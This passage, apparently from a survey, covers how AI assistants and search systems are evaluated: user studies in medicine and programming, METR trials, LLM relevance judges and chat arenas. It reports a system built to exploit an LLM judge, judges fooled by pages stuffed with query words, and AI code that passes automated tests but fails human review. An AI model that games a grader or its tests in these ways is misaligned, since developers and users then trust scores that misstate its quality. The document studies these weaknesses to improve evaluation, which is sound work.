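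To find out where the loss arose, Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a person got a question wrong even though the model always got it right by itself. There were more than 300 of these conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama.

| What the chatbot told the person | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

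In about a third of the failures with GPT-4o, the person had the right answer on the screen but submitted another one. More often, the person never received the right answer. In 69 per cent of these conversations, the first real prompt did not closely match the question. Many people asked something related but different, or left out a fact the problem depended on.

In one of the study's questions, a number rounded to the nearest hundred gives 500, and participants have to pick which of four numbers it could not have been. Someone might ask the chatbot only how to round to the nearest hundred, get a correct explanation and still pick the wrong number. A benchmark that gives the model the whole question can't detect this kind of failure. Only 34 per cent of all the study's conversations followed the benchmark's pattern, in which the person copies the question, the model answers it and the person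 submits that answer.

People with poor search results compensated by searching more, which could hide a search engine's faults. By contrast, people using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57 per cent of questions and more accurate on 15 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that searchers can see when results are bad and know to try again, but a fluent reply to an incomplete question gives no sign that anything is missing.

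However, people using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44 per cent of questions, partly because they caught some of its mistakes, and less accurate on 39 per cent. The gap between the two models therefore narrowed, because people got less out of the strong model and made up for some of the weak one's faults. Both chatbots were still useful. When people answered a question first and then consulted a chatbot, they corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers and changed only 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones.

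### Patients who do not know what to mention

The loss can be much larger when people describe a medical problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. The language models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9 per cent of the scenarios, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this drop to users giving the models incomplete or inaccurate information.

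Users are only partly responsible for this, because patients often don't know which facts matter, and doctors learn to ask. Hua and colleagues tested whether newer models ask, using OpenAI's latest chat model as of July 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient in that case later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could be a sign of a life-threatening complication.

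In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. When Hua and colleagues added an instruction to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave this early advice, but only one model began by asking the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The experiment used four invented cases, each run once per model and condition, so it cannot show how often this happens. But it shows how a model could do very well on a benchmark that lists every symptom and still miss the diagnosis when a patient has to supply them.

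Breda and colleagues tested the benefit of asking questions on a much larger scale, with real illnesses. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five assistants built on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the other four asked for more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. For 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a clinician, doctors checked whether that diagnosis was among the assistant's top five. The four interviewing assistants included it about 72 to 78 per cent of the time, a rate on average 27.6 per cent higher than the user-led assistant's.

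Better questions can therefore recover a good part of what users leave out, without a better model. But Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list of diagnoses, while Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded. A user can still overlook or reject a correct diagnosis on the list.

It also matters who judges the result. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) compared a structured assistant with a plain chatbot built on the same model, among 802 adults preparing to see a doctor. The structured assistant was more beneficial, but clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' own. A benchmark that predicted one set of ratings well could fail to predict the other.

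Sometimes the tool gives wrong advice even when the description is complete. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. Naming a condition and deciding how quickly someone needs a doctor are different skills, so a high score on the first does not establish the second.

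People with medical training can get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model made the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for the others. The students already knew which details mattered, and the written cases included those details.

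Training does not remove every problem, though. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The researchers did not tell them that the model was wrong on some questions. The doctors became more accurate overall but lost some accuracy by trusting some of its wrong answers, whereas people in *ChatBench* lost accuracy by ignoring good advice. A benchmark score alone cannot predict either loss, because both depend on whether the user can tell good answers from bad ones.

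Even a real gain in diagnosis may not improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. About half of the officers had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, with an interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the model had few failures to prevent, and the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

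### Experienced programmers

Programming is a harder test because the users are experts working on their own tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

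The trial measured the proportional change in time:

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}}-1$$

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent ($S=-0.24$). Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. But tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI ($S=+0.19$), after an adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. If Becker and colleagues had relied on the developers' own reports, they would have concluded that AI saved time.

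METR also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial (*Research Update*, 2025). It passed the projects' automated tests 38 per cent of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to use. The four that had passed the tests still needed about 26 minutes more work on average, mostly because they lacked proper tests of their own, documentation or correct formatting. The average task had taken people about 1.3 hours.

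Much of the loss here came from the task, because mature projects have standards that the task description never mentions and the automated tests don't check. The model lacked the developers' knowledge of these standards. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

Simple arithmetic shows why this can cost an expert time. Suppose a task takes $T$ minutes by hand and checking the AI's attempt takes $c$ minutes. The attempt is usable with probability $p$, and otherwise the person starts again. The AI saves time on average only if

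$$c+(1-p)T<T,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{T}$$

If checking takes 15 minutes, someone who needs an hour for the task saves time on average when the AI succeeds more than 25 per cent of the time. For an expert who needs only 20 minutes, the AI must succeed more than 75 per cent of the time. A benchmark reports the success rate $p$, but not how long checking takes or how long the person would need without the AI. The trial is consistent with this, since developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well.

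This doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because the developers didn't have to use AI when the trial allowed it and could have kept their usual speed by ignoring it whenever it was unlikely to help. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism contributed. Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace.

These results are for tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

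| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, though neither excludes zero effect. METR believes they probably understate the saving. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Random assignment makes a comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit, and these developers withheld the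 ones on which AI would have helped most.

Such a trial gets harder to run as the tools get better, because fewer people will agree to go without them. The alternatives rely on stronger assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47 per cent more lines for each hour of expected work but took longer to finish.

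### Benchmarks built from real work

Exam questions are a poor sample of what users want, just as TREC's early web queries were a poor sample of what people searched for. Building benchmarks from work that people need done would fix that, but it would not guarantee a realistic score.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a program scores each solution by running tests. For a report published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions. These came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

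The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR counted this rate as a perfect score, so a model with 34 per cent approval would get 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the automated scores were on average 24 points higher than the scores based on the maintainers' verdicts. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or broke other code, and others did not fix the original problem.

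METR cautions that this is not a limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again. In *ChatBench*, adding a person usually lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, but here a person's feedback would probably have raised the models' success rate. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate or understate how well it works with a person, depending on what the person adds.

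The Remote Labor Index goes further than SWE-bench Verified by giving AI agents real freelance projects and having people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. This addresses both unrepresentative tasks and automated tests that miss what clients care about. When a client hands over a whole project and waits for the result, the agent's score should closely reflect the quality of work the client would get.

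The score is a weaker guide to other uses. A freelance project comes with a brief from someone who has worked out what they want, but many people consult an assistant because they cannot yet state their problem clearly, like the patient who suspected food poisoning. The score also does not show how much time a person would save by working with the agent, since that also depends on how quickly they could do the job themselves and check the agent's result.

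*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes that developers report both a model's own scores and how well people do when working with it. It suggests starting with a test on real software problems under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together at the same time, and the two working separately and passing the work back and forth. Recruiting people for every new model would be expensive.

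Simulated users would be cheaper than real ones, and Chang and colleagues tried them. At first, their simulator made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. After they trained it on real conversations, the correlation between its results and real users' accuracy on new questions rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. For Llama, though, the correlation was already 0.61 when the model answered the questions freely by itself.

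## Language models as judges of search results and of answers

An LLM judge replaces the people who grade search results or answers, and a program uses its grades exactly as it would use theirs. But the judge is another proxy for the user, and it is often the same kind of model as the system it grades.

### A prompt and a grade

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, turned TREC's instructions for human judges into a prompt. A shortened version for one of TREC's queries might read:

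> Score this web page for the query below. Give 2 if the page is mainly about the topic or has vital information on it, 1 if a report on the topic could use some of it, and 0 otherwise.
>
> Query: hubble telescope achievements. The searcher wants the space telescope's scientific achievements since launch. Pages that cover only its faults and repairs do not count.
>
> Page: (text of the page)
>
> Consider what the searcher wants. Score how well the page matches that, then how trustworthy the page is, then the page overall. Reply with the three scores only.

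Suppose the page is a newspaper story about astronauts repairing the telescope. It mentions Hubble in every paragraph but reports no discoveries. A good judge would give it 0 for match, 2 for trust and 0 overall. The program stores the overall score as the document's grade, so the page adds nothing to the nDCG of a system that retrieves it.

Thomas and colleagues ran 32 versions of the prompt on 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from TREC, using a version of GPT-4. They measured agreement with TREC's judges by Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

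$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of documents on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of documents and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6.

Kappa between GPT-4 and TREC's judges ranged from 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the prompt. Asking for separate scores for match and trust helped most. Thomas and colleagues then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why some wordings worked better than others. They calculated a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained people judging TREC documents, so GPT-4 with a good prompt matched TREC's judges about as well as another person would have.

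The more important test took place at Bing, where searchers had marked results as good, neutral or bad for their own searches. Their marks gave about 2.5 million pairs in which one result was better than the other. A judge was accurate on a pair if it scored the better result higher.

| Judge | Accuracy, compared with typical crowd workers | Cost, compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
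| GPT-4 | +28% | one twentieth |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |

Agreement counted as evidence here because the model's labels were compared with the searchers' own judgments, and human judges did worse on the same test. Bing also retrained parts of its ranking system on the model's labels, and Thomas and colleagues say this produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step.

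Bing chose its prompt because the model's labels agreed with searchers when using it, so the measured agreement is slightly too high. On TREC's data, though, a prompt that did best on half the documents almost always did well on the other half. The searchers' descriptions of what they wanted also helped the model, and Thomas and colleagues expect its labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which come without a description.

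### Lenient judges and close contests

Later work confirms that the description matters. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on three TREC collections. Models given only the query marked many more documents as relevant and agreed less with people. The query "hubble telescope achievements" alone gives a model no reason to reject the repair story. Adding a description improved agreement, even when another language model had generated it from the query and some example documents.

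*NormasTCU* (2026), a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, shows the same leniency. Every model tested gave fewer "irrelevant" labels than any of the human judges. Yet the least lenient model was not always the best at ranking search systems. Leniency does not change the ranking if it raises every system's score by a similar amount.

Not every LLM judge is lenient, though. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 judged whether images and text matched, labelling 6,554 pairs for about $6. A human expert agreed with 83 per cent of the matches it accepted, but it missed about a third of the pairs that the expert accepted. GPT-4 was also stricter than TREC's judges in the 2023 experiment. A team therefore can't correct for a judge's leniency without measuring it on the team's own material.

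Some errors are worse than leniency because they favour particular documents. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi et al., 2025) compared models' labels with those of TREC's judges. According to Soboroff's summary, many of the passages that models wrongly labelled relevant contained words from the query. Someone could therefore raise a page's score by filling it with likely search terms.

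For ranking systems, the largest public trial took place at TREC in 2024. The organisers used *UMBRELA* (2024), an open-source imitation of Bing's LLM judge, to grade results for 301 queries, and people judged 27 of the queries. To compare the two resulting rankings of 75 entries, they used Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, if $d$ is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders,

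$$\tau=1-2d$$

Tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on about one pair in 18. Upadhyay and colleagues, who ran the comparison, concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace fully manual ones.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that many of those pairs were easy. Among the top 20 systems, tau fell to 0.51, so the rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. Some of the disagreement in the TREC trial is probably chance, because people judged only 27 queries. But Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, also found that LLM judgments ranked the best systems unfairly. The LLM judgments produced a very high rate of false positives, which are differences that look statistically significant but are not by human judgments. These weaknesses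 are serious because developers trying to improve a good system are always comparing systems near the top.

### When the system copies the judge

Clarke and Dietz's main objection would hold even if the judge agreed closely with people today. The argument goes as follows:

1. An LLM judge takes a query and a document and returns a grade.
2. A search system can run the same computation on the documents it finds and sort them by grade.
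3. If the judge's grades define the best possible order and the system has sorted by those grades, its nDCG is 1.
4. This is true whether the grades are right or wrong.

A perfect score therefore shows only that the system and the judge did the same thing. The third step assumes the system has found every document the judge likes, so in practice the score would fall a little short of 1.

Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues raised this concern before UMBRELA, in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023). They got a tau of 0.86 with the older GPT-3.5 but still warned against replacing human judges, partly because models would end up grading the output of models.

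Clarke's team tested the argument by entering the 2024 track with a system built to exploit the judge. The system pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches, then used GPT-4o to grade them and to compare the best ones in pairs. The entry ranked fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. The team did not use UMBRELA's prompt, so keeping a judge's prompt secret would give little protection.

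To simulate what would happen if everyone did this, Clarke and Dietz then re-ranked each entry using UMBRELA's grades and scored it again.

| Systems compared | Tau, original entries | Tau, after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

After re-ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA as the judge. People's judgments gave the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72.

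The inflated scores are the clearest result, and we would expect them if the argument is right. The evidence that copying the judge scrambles the order of systems is weaker. Among the top 20, tau was already low and fell only slightly. The tau of −0.40 comes from five systems, and means that the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Re-ranking had also made the systems more alike, and with 27 queries even human judges could hardly separate systems whose scores were within 0.04 of each other.

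Re-ranking by UMBRELA's grades also consistently raised the systems' scores from human judges. The grades therefore contained real information about relevance, so honest developers have a good reason to use a similar model in their systems, which would unintentionally weaken the test. Even partial overlap between the judge and a system may be enough to weaken it. Clarke and Dietz cite *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), in which Balog and colleagues found that LLM judges substantially favoured search systems that use language models.

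### Is the judge a ceiling?

Soboroff objects to LLM judges for a related reason. No system can score higher than whatever supplied the answer key. A system that finds a good document the judge wrongly rejected loses credit for it. When a better model comes out, systems built on it will disagree with the old model's judgments and seem to have got worse.

Soboroff had seen something similar in 2001, when he scored TREC systems by treating documents picked at random from the pool as relevant. The best systems ranked among the worst, because random picks favoured documents that many systems had found, while the best systems owed their success to documents that others missed.

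He accepts that human judges set a ceiling too. A ceiling alone does not put systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right about 90 per cent of documents, and the test counts how often a system agrees with the judge.

| System | Right about | Agrees with the judge on |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 90% |
| Mediocre, with its own mistakes | 80% | 74% |
| Copy of the judge | 90% | 100% |

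The mediocre system agrees with the judge when both are right or both are wrong, which is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$ of the time. The judge correctly places it below the flawless system. Only the copy scores above a better system, because it shares the judge's mistakes. The ceiling is therefore most harmful when some of the systems resemble the judge. Soboroff points out that developers are certain to build systems on the same models used as judges.

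In their 2026 paper on validity, Thomas and colleagues reply that critics have often shown only that LLM judges and human judges disagree, not which of them is wrong. Finding out requires comparing both with the people who had the information need, as Bing did. They also argue that banning LLM judges would not remove circularity, since a person who ranked some documents and then graded that ranking would create the same problem. The evaluation needs to stay more accurate than the system it evaluates. In search it usually can, because a judge can take hours and read a description of the need, while the search engine has a fraction of a second and a few words.

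This is a good answer to the complaint about the top 20 systems, where the human judgments may be partly at fault. It does not answer the circularity argument, because a system that copies the judge gets a near-perfect score whether or not people are right. Thomas and colleagues accept this and respond with their general remedy, which is to improve the evaluation.

The judge's advantage in time is much smaller with assistants, which may spend minutes on an answer and use a model as capable as the judge. The judge then needs information that the assistant lacks. Soboroff makes an exception for judges that have such information, such as a model trained on people's judgments for the topics in the test. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) built such judges in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* by training a small model for each topic on one person's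 judgments. As few as 128 judgments per topic made comparisons between systems more reliable than the usual practice of counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. The models' rankings of systems correlated above 0.94 with rankings from human judgments. For an assistant, the extra information might be an expert's reference answer or a record of what the user was trying to do, though either takes more work than writing a prompt.

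### Judges that agree with one another

Taking the majority view of several models can catch one model's mistakes, but only if the others don't make the same ones. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 80 per cent when they all make the same mistakes.

LLM judges seem closer to the second case. Keller and colleagues report that Fröbe and colleagues found high agreement among models judging relevance, which may give a biased picture of what is relevant. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found the same pattern in grading essays by graduate students writing in a second language. Models agreed with each other more than with human graders in virtually all comparisons. Human graders also agreed more with each other than with models, but the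 gap was smaller. Agreement among several models is weaker confirmation of a grade than the same agreement among people.

### Onlookers and users

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared first-party and third-party ratings of 1,920 conversations with four chatbots designed to be empathetic. The first parties were the users, who role-played an emotional situation, chatted for six turns and rated the conversation. Three paid readers and GPT-4 later rated each finished conversation as third parties.

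| Correlation with users' ratings | Human onlookers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Average scores of whole systems | 0.97 | 0.99 |

As at Bing, the model predicted users' opinions better than onlookers did. One reason may be that the onlookers barely agreed with each other, so their ratings could not have followed the users' closely. Users' ratings of the chatbots also depended on whether the situation was happy or sad, a pattern that was absent from the onlookers' ratings.

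Even GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in users' ratings ($0.59^2\approx0.35$). That may be enough to tell a good chatbot from a bad one, but not to decide whether a particular conversation went well. The chatbots were also much weaker than current assistants, and the users were acting out problems that weren't their own.

In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues studied ratings from real users of a chatbot in service at Amazon. An LLM judge scored each answer on six qualities, such as whether it covered the whole question and kept to its sources. Users could give answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, but they rated fewer than 5 per cent of them. Zhao and colleagues used the rated answers to work out how the six scores relate to users' ratings, then predicted ratings for all the answers before and after an update.

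| Estimated change in ratings after the update | From users' clicks | From the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the topic the update targeted | −0.362 | −0.029 |
| All questions | +0.164 | −0.059 |

On the targeted topic, both methods showed a decline, but the judge's estimate was less than a tenth as large. Over all questions, the two estimates had opposite signs. Zhao and colleagues trust the judge more, because people who bother to click tend to have strong feelings. That's plausible, but the disagreement can't show which method is more accurate, for the reason Thomas and colleagues give. The judge's estimate also depends on the same few clicks, which were used to link its scores to ratings. And Amazon compared February with March instead of assigning users at random. The number of questions rose from 1,413 to 6,616 between those months, so the users and their questions may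 have changed along with the model.

### What to check before trusting a judge

A team that wants a model to grade its assistant first needs some ratings from people who asked it for help with their own problems. These users should also say what they were trying to do, and the team should seek out users who would not have left a rating unprompted. The team can then measure how often the LLM judge agrees with these users, and whether other people reading the same conversations would agree with them more often. High agreement with paid raters, or with another model, does not show that the judge agrees with the users.

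The sample should include the comparisons the team will make. A judge that can distinguish last year's assistant from this year's may be useless for choosing between two slightly different versions. The team should also reword the judge's prompt a few times and check whether the same version still wins.

Next, the team should find out where else it uses the judge. If the same model, or one trained on its grades, helped train the assistant or picks the best of its draft answers, the judge's scores will be too high. People or an unrelated judge should then make the final comparison, although a model from another company may make many of the same mistakes. The team can also test the judge with planted errors, such as an answer that repeats the question's key words without answering it.

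These checks become outdated as the assistant, its users and the judge change. At Bing, trained people relabel a sample of the model's recent labels every week, and specialists investigate any shift in how often the people and the model disagree. Large shifts have been rare, and the specialists have agreed with the model's labels as often as with the people's. Bing has also had to collect harder examples over time, because its judges became so good at the old ones that the test could no longer distinguish between the judges.

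## How paired comparison works, from merged search results to chat arenas

In a paired comparison, a person sees the output of two systems and shows which they prefer by clicking or voting. Human and LLM judges, by contrast, usually grade one document or answer at a time. Search engineers have used paired comparisons to evaluate rankings since the 2000s, and public arenas now use them to rank chat assistants.

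Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017), in a paper first published in 2005, tracked people's eyes while they searched and compared their clicks with human judgments of the results. The clicks were informative but biased. A click was therefore poor evidence that a page was relevant, but clicks were, on average, reasonably accurate signs that a person preferred one result to another. Interleaving uses this by having searchers choose between two ranking systems without knowing it.

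### Team-draft interleaving, step by step

Engineers call the best-known version team-draft interleaving because it works like two captains picking teams for a game. Suppose the engineers want to compare systems A and B, and someone searches for "dripping tap".

| Rank | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair video | Plumber's guide |
| 2 | Plumber's guide | Water company's advice |
| 3 | Hardware shop | Repair video |
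| 4 | Forum thread | History of taps |

A program builds one merged list of four results:

1. It tosses a coin to decide which system picks first. A wins and picks its top result, the repair video.
2. B picks its highest result that is not yet in the list, the plumber's guide.
3. The program tosses the coin again, and this time B wins. Its top result is already in the list, so it picks the water company's advice.
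4. A's first two results are both in the list, so it picks the hardware shop.

| Rank | Merged list | Picked by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair video | A |
| 2 | Plumber's guide | B |
| 3 | Water company's advice | B |
| 4 | Hardware shop | A |

The searcher sees only the middle column, which looks like any other page of results. She clicks the plumber's guide and then the water company's advice. B picked both, so B wins this search two clicks to none. If she had clicked the guide and the shop, the search would have been a tie. The engineers count each system's wins over thousands of searches and check whether the margin is larger than chance would produce.

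The coin tosses are necessary because people tend to click the top result whatever it is, and without them A would always have the top place. When both systems rank the same page first, the toss also determines which gets the credit, so over many searches that page helps each about equally. The credit for a single search is still crude, since A got none for the click on the plumber's guide even though it had ranked that page second.

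### Tests on rankings of known quality

In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008) tested whether interleaving picks the better ranking in comparisons where they already knew the answer. They deliberately worsened the rankings of an online scientific paper archive's search engine, for instance by shuffling the top results or swapping some of them with lower-ranked ones. More swaps made a ranking worse. The archive's ordinary users then searched with these rankings.

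The researchers first tried measures like those used in A/B tests, such as how often people clicked nothing, how many results they clicked, how soon they clicked and how often they reworded the query. None of these reliably put the rankings in the right order, but interleaving did. *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008) summarises their main explanation, that a merged list gives searchers the easier task of expressing a relative preference.

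This is unusually good evidence for an online measure because the right order was known. In most studies of the offline–online gap, two measures disagree and researchers cannot tell which is wrong. The experiment is also an early example of deliberately breaking something to test a measure, as Thomas and colleagues recommend. However, real improvements to a search engine are often much subtler than the effect of shuffling a list.

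In *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, Radlinski and Craswell (2010) therefore looked at smaller differences, using Bing. They found that interleaving could detect very small differences given enough live searches, as could scores such as nDCG given enough judged queries. In *Large-Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012) combined data from two commercial search engines and the scientific archive. Interleaving results largely matched human relevance judgments about which ranking was better, and interleaving needed far less traffic than other click measures to reach a reliable result.

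The agreement with judges suggests that some of the apparent gap between offline scores and live results exists because live measures are too noisy to detect a real improvement. Judges and clicks could still both be wrong, though. Searchers choose what to click from a title and a short extract, so a page with a promising title but poor content could get both clicks and good ratings from judges.

The method is still in use. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (Türkmen and Hienert, 2026) used it to compare five ways of recommending related items on a search site for social scientists. The site merged suggestions from two systems at a time into a list of up to ten, and the system with more clicks won. Users preferred suggestions close in meaning to the item they were viewing over those that merely shared its words, though the results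 varied between types of material, such as datasets and publications.

### Why one person's choice needs less data

An A/B test compares different people. Some people click on everything and others hardly click at all, and this variation can hide a small difference between two systems. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of some outcome between people, and put $n$ people in each group. The variance of the estimated difference between the systems is then

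$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ \text{for separate groups},\qquad \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}\ \text{if the same } n \text{ people try both systems}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's outcomes with the two systems. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the second variance is a fifth of the first, so a fifth as many people per system would be enough. The A/B test also needs a new group for each system, so in total the paired test needs only a tenth as many people.

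Another advantage of interleaving is that the searcher sees both systems' results at the same time. Suppose A and B each find a page that explains how to fix the tap, but B's page is clearer. In an A/B test, people in both groups click one page and leave, so both systems get the same number of clicks. In a merged list, the searcher can see both pages and click the clearer one.

Despite this sensitivity, interleaving shows engineers only which ranking won. The searcher who clicked two of B's results may not have fixed the dripping tap, and if both systems are terrible, one still wins. Engineers still need A/B tests to compare page designs, which can't be interleaved, and to find out whether a change brings people back the next week.

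### How an arena works

Interleaving is possible because a search page can be divided into separate results. Two written answers can't be merged this way, because half of one explanation followed by half of another would make no sense. Chat arenas therefore show both answers whole.

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues describe the best-known chat arena in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its creators, students and researchers in a group called LMSYS, launched it in late April that year, and it collected 4,700 votes on nine open models in its first week. The site is now called Arena, and it had collected over 3 million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared in 2025.

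A visitor types any prompt, such as a question about the dripping tap. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both, and then votes for one, declares a tie or presses a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. If a model's replies reveal its identity during the chat, the vote doesn't count.

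*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's first 243,329 conversations, from about 90,000 users. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most ended after a single prompt. The site favoured pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation, this cut the votes needed to estimate head-to-head win rates from 6,800 with random pairing to 4,400, but the votes needed to estimate the models' ratings fell only from 17,200 to 16,400.

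Chiang and colleagues also asked graduate students to judge a sample of the battles again, without knowing which model was which. The students spent three to five minutes on each and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 per cent. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

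### From votes to ratings

An arena with 50 models has 1,225 possible pairs, and some of them may hardly ever meet. To put all the models in one order, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single rating. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the probability that it wins a vote between them is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 0 gives 50 per cent and a lead of 400 gives about 91 per cent. The 400 is a convention from chess that only sets the size of a point. To fit the model, a program searches for the ratings under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. If model $i$ beat model $j$ in $w_{ij}$ votes, it maximises

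$$\prod_{i\neq j}p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}$$

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

Suppose X beats Y in 60 of 100 votes, Y beats Z in 60 of 100, and X and Z are never compared. A 60 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of 70.4 points, so X leads Z by 141 points and has a predicted win rate of 69 per cent against it. A new model can therefore be ranked without being compared with every other model.

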